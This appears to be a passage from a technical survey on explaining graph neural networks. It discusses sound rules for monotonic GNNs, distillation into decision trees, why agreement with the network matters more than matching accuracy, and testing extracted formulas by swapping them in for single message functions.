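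A monotonic network can also have so many sound rules that it is hard to understand. On one benchmark, a network with 75% accuracy had 13,640 sound rules with a single condition each. All of them describe the network correctly, but many may be false about the world. The researchers tested only rules with one or two conditions, so a particular prediction could still depend on a longer rule.

Many knowledge-graph models add a scoring function, which combines the states of two nodes to decide whether a link exists. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) shows that the small-graph check still works if the scoring function is also monotonic.

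### Distillation into decision trees

Distillation trains a readable model, the surrogate, to imitate a network. Pluska and colleagues use a series of decision trees as the surrogate. A tree in the first layer might test whether a node has any red neighbours and, if so, whether it has more than one, which sorts the nodes into those with none, exactly one, and several. The next tree can test how many of a node's neighbours belong to a given group, so a series of trees can express any statement in C². Each tree is trained on the node states of a message-passing layer in the GNN.

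The surrogates were about as accurate as the GNNs. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, the method found a rule that compares the number of nodes with 12 and is over 99% accurate. Pluska and colleagues say that no earlier GNN or explanation method had revealed this rule. It suggests that a classifier can score well on this dataset without using any chemistry.

But the rule may not describe how the GNN makes its predictions. In the GCN that Pluska and colleagues define, the last step averages the node states. If we put two separate copies of an eight-node molecule into one graph, every node keeps its state, so the average and the prediction stay the same. But the rule gives a different answer, because the number of nodes goes from 8 to 16. A GCN of this kind therefore can't be computing the rule, no matter how often the two agree on real molecules.

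Pluska and colleagues state that their goal is a readable model of the data, with the GNN as a guide. When the true rule was a C² statement, their surrogate was more accurate than the GNN, so the two must have disagreed on some inputs.

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish functional interpretations, which describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, from mechanistic ones, which describe the operations in between. To support even a functional claim, researchers have to compare the surrogate $g$ with the network $f$ and not with the true labels:

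$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(G_i) = f(G_i)\big].$$

Similar accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring how often the two models agree. If both are right on 90% of graphs in a yes-or-no task, they could agree on anywhere from 80% of the graphs, if their mistakes never overlap, to all of them, if they make the same mistakes.

Even if an extracted formula or rule matches a network's outputs on all test data, the network may use a different mechanism. For example, breadth-first search would have matched the earlier network on every test graph, although that network computed reachability from its distance estimate.

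Some methods keep the surrogate closer to the mechanism by replacing the network one piece at a time. *DT+GNN* (2022) designs the GNN so that decision trees can replace its parts. A similar 2024 method by Müller and colleagues, as described by Pluska and colleagues, trains a GNN with nearly categorical node states and then replaces each small network inside it with a tree. Both methods need a special architecture, so they can't explain an ordinary GNN that is already in use.

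Flattening several layers into one large tree isn't practical. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the computation required by the obvious method grows exponentially with the depth of the flattened tree. The paper proves that a more efficient method exists if linear probes can read the tree's intermediate decisions from the hidden states, but it doesn't claim the method is practical for large graphs.

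Researchers can also test a formula or tree more directly by putting it in place of a single message function, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and comparing both the hidden states and the outputs with the original network's on unfamiliar graphs. The software from Tan and colleagues makes this replacement easy and lets the rest of the network continue training afterwards. For interpretation, the comparison has to come before that extra training, because the other layers can learn to compensate for a wrong formula.
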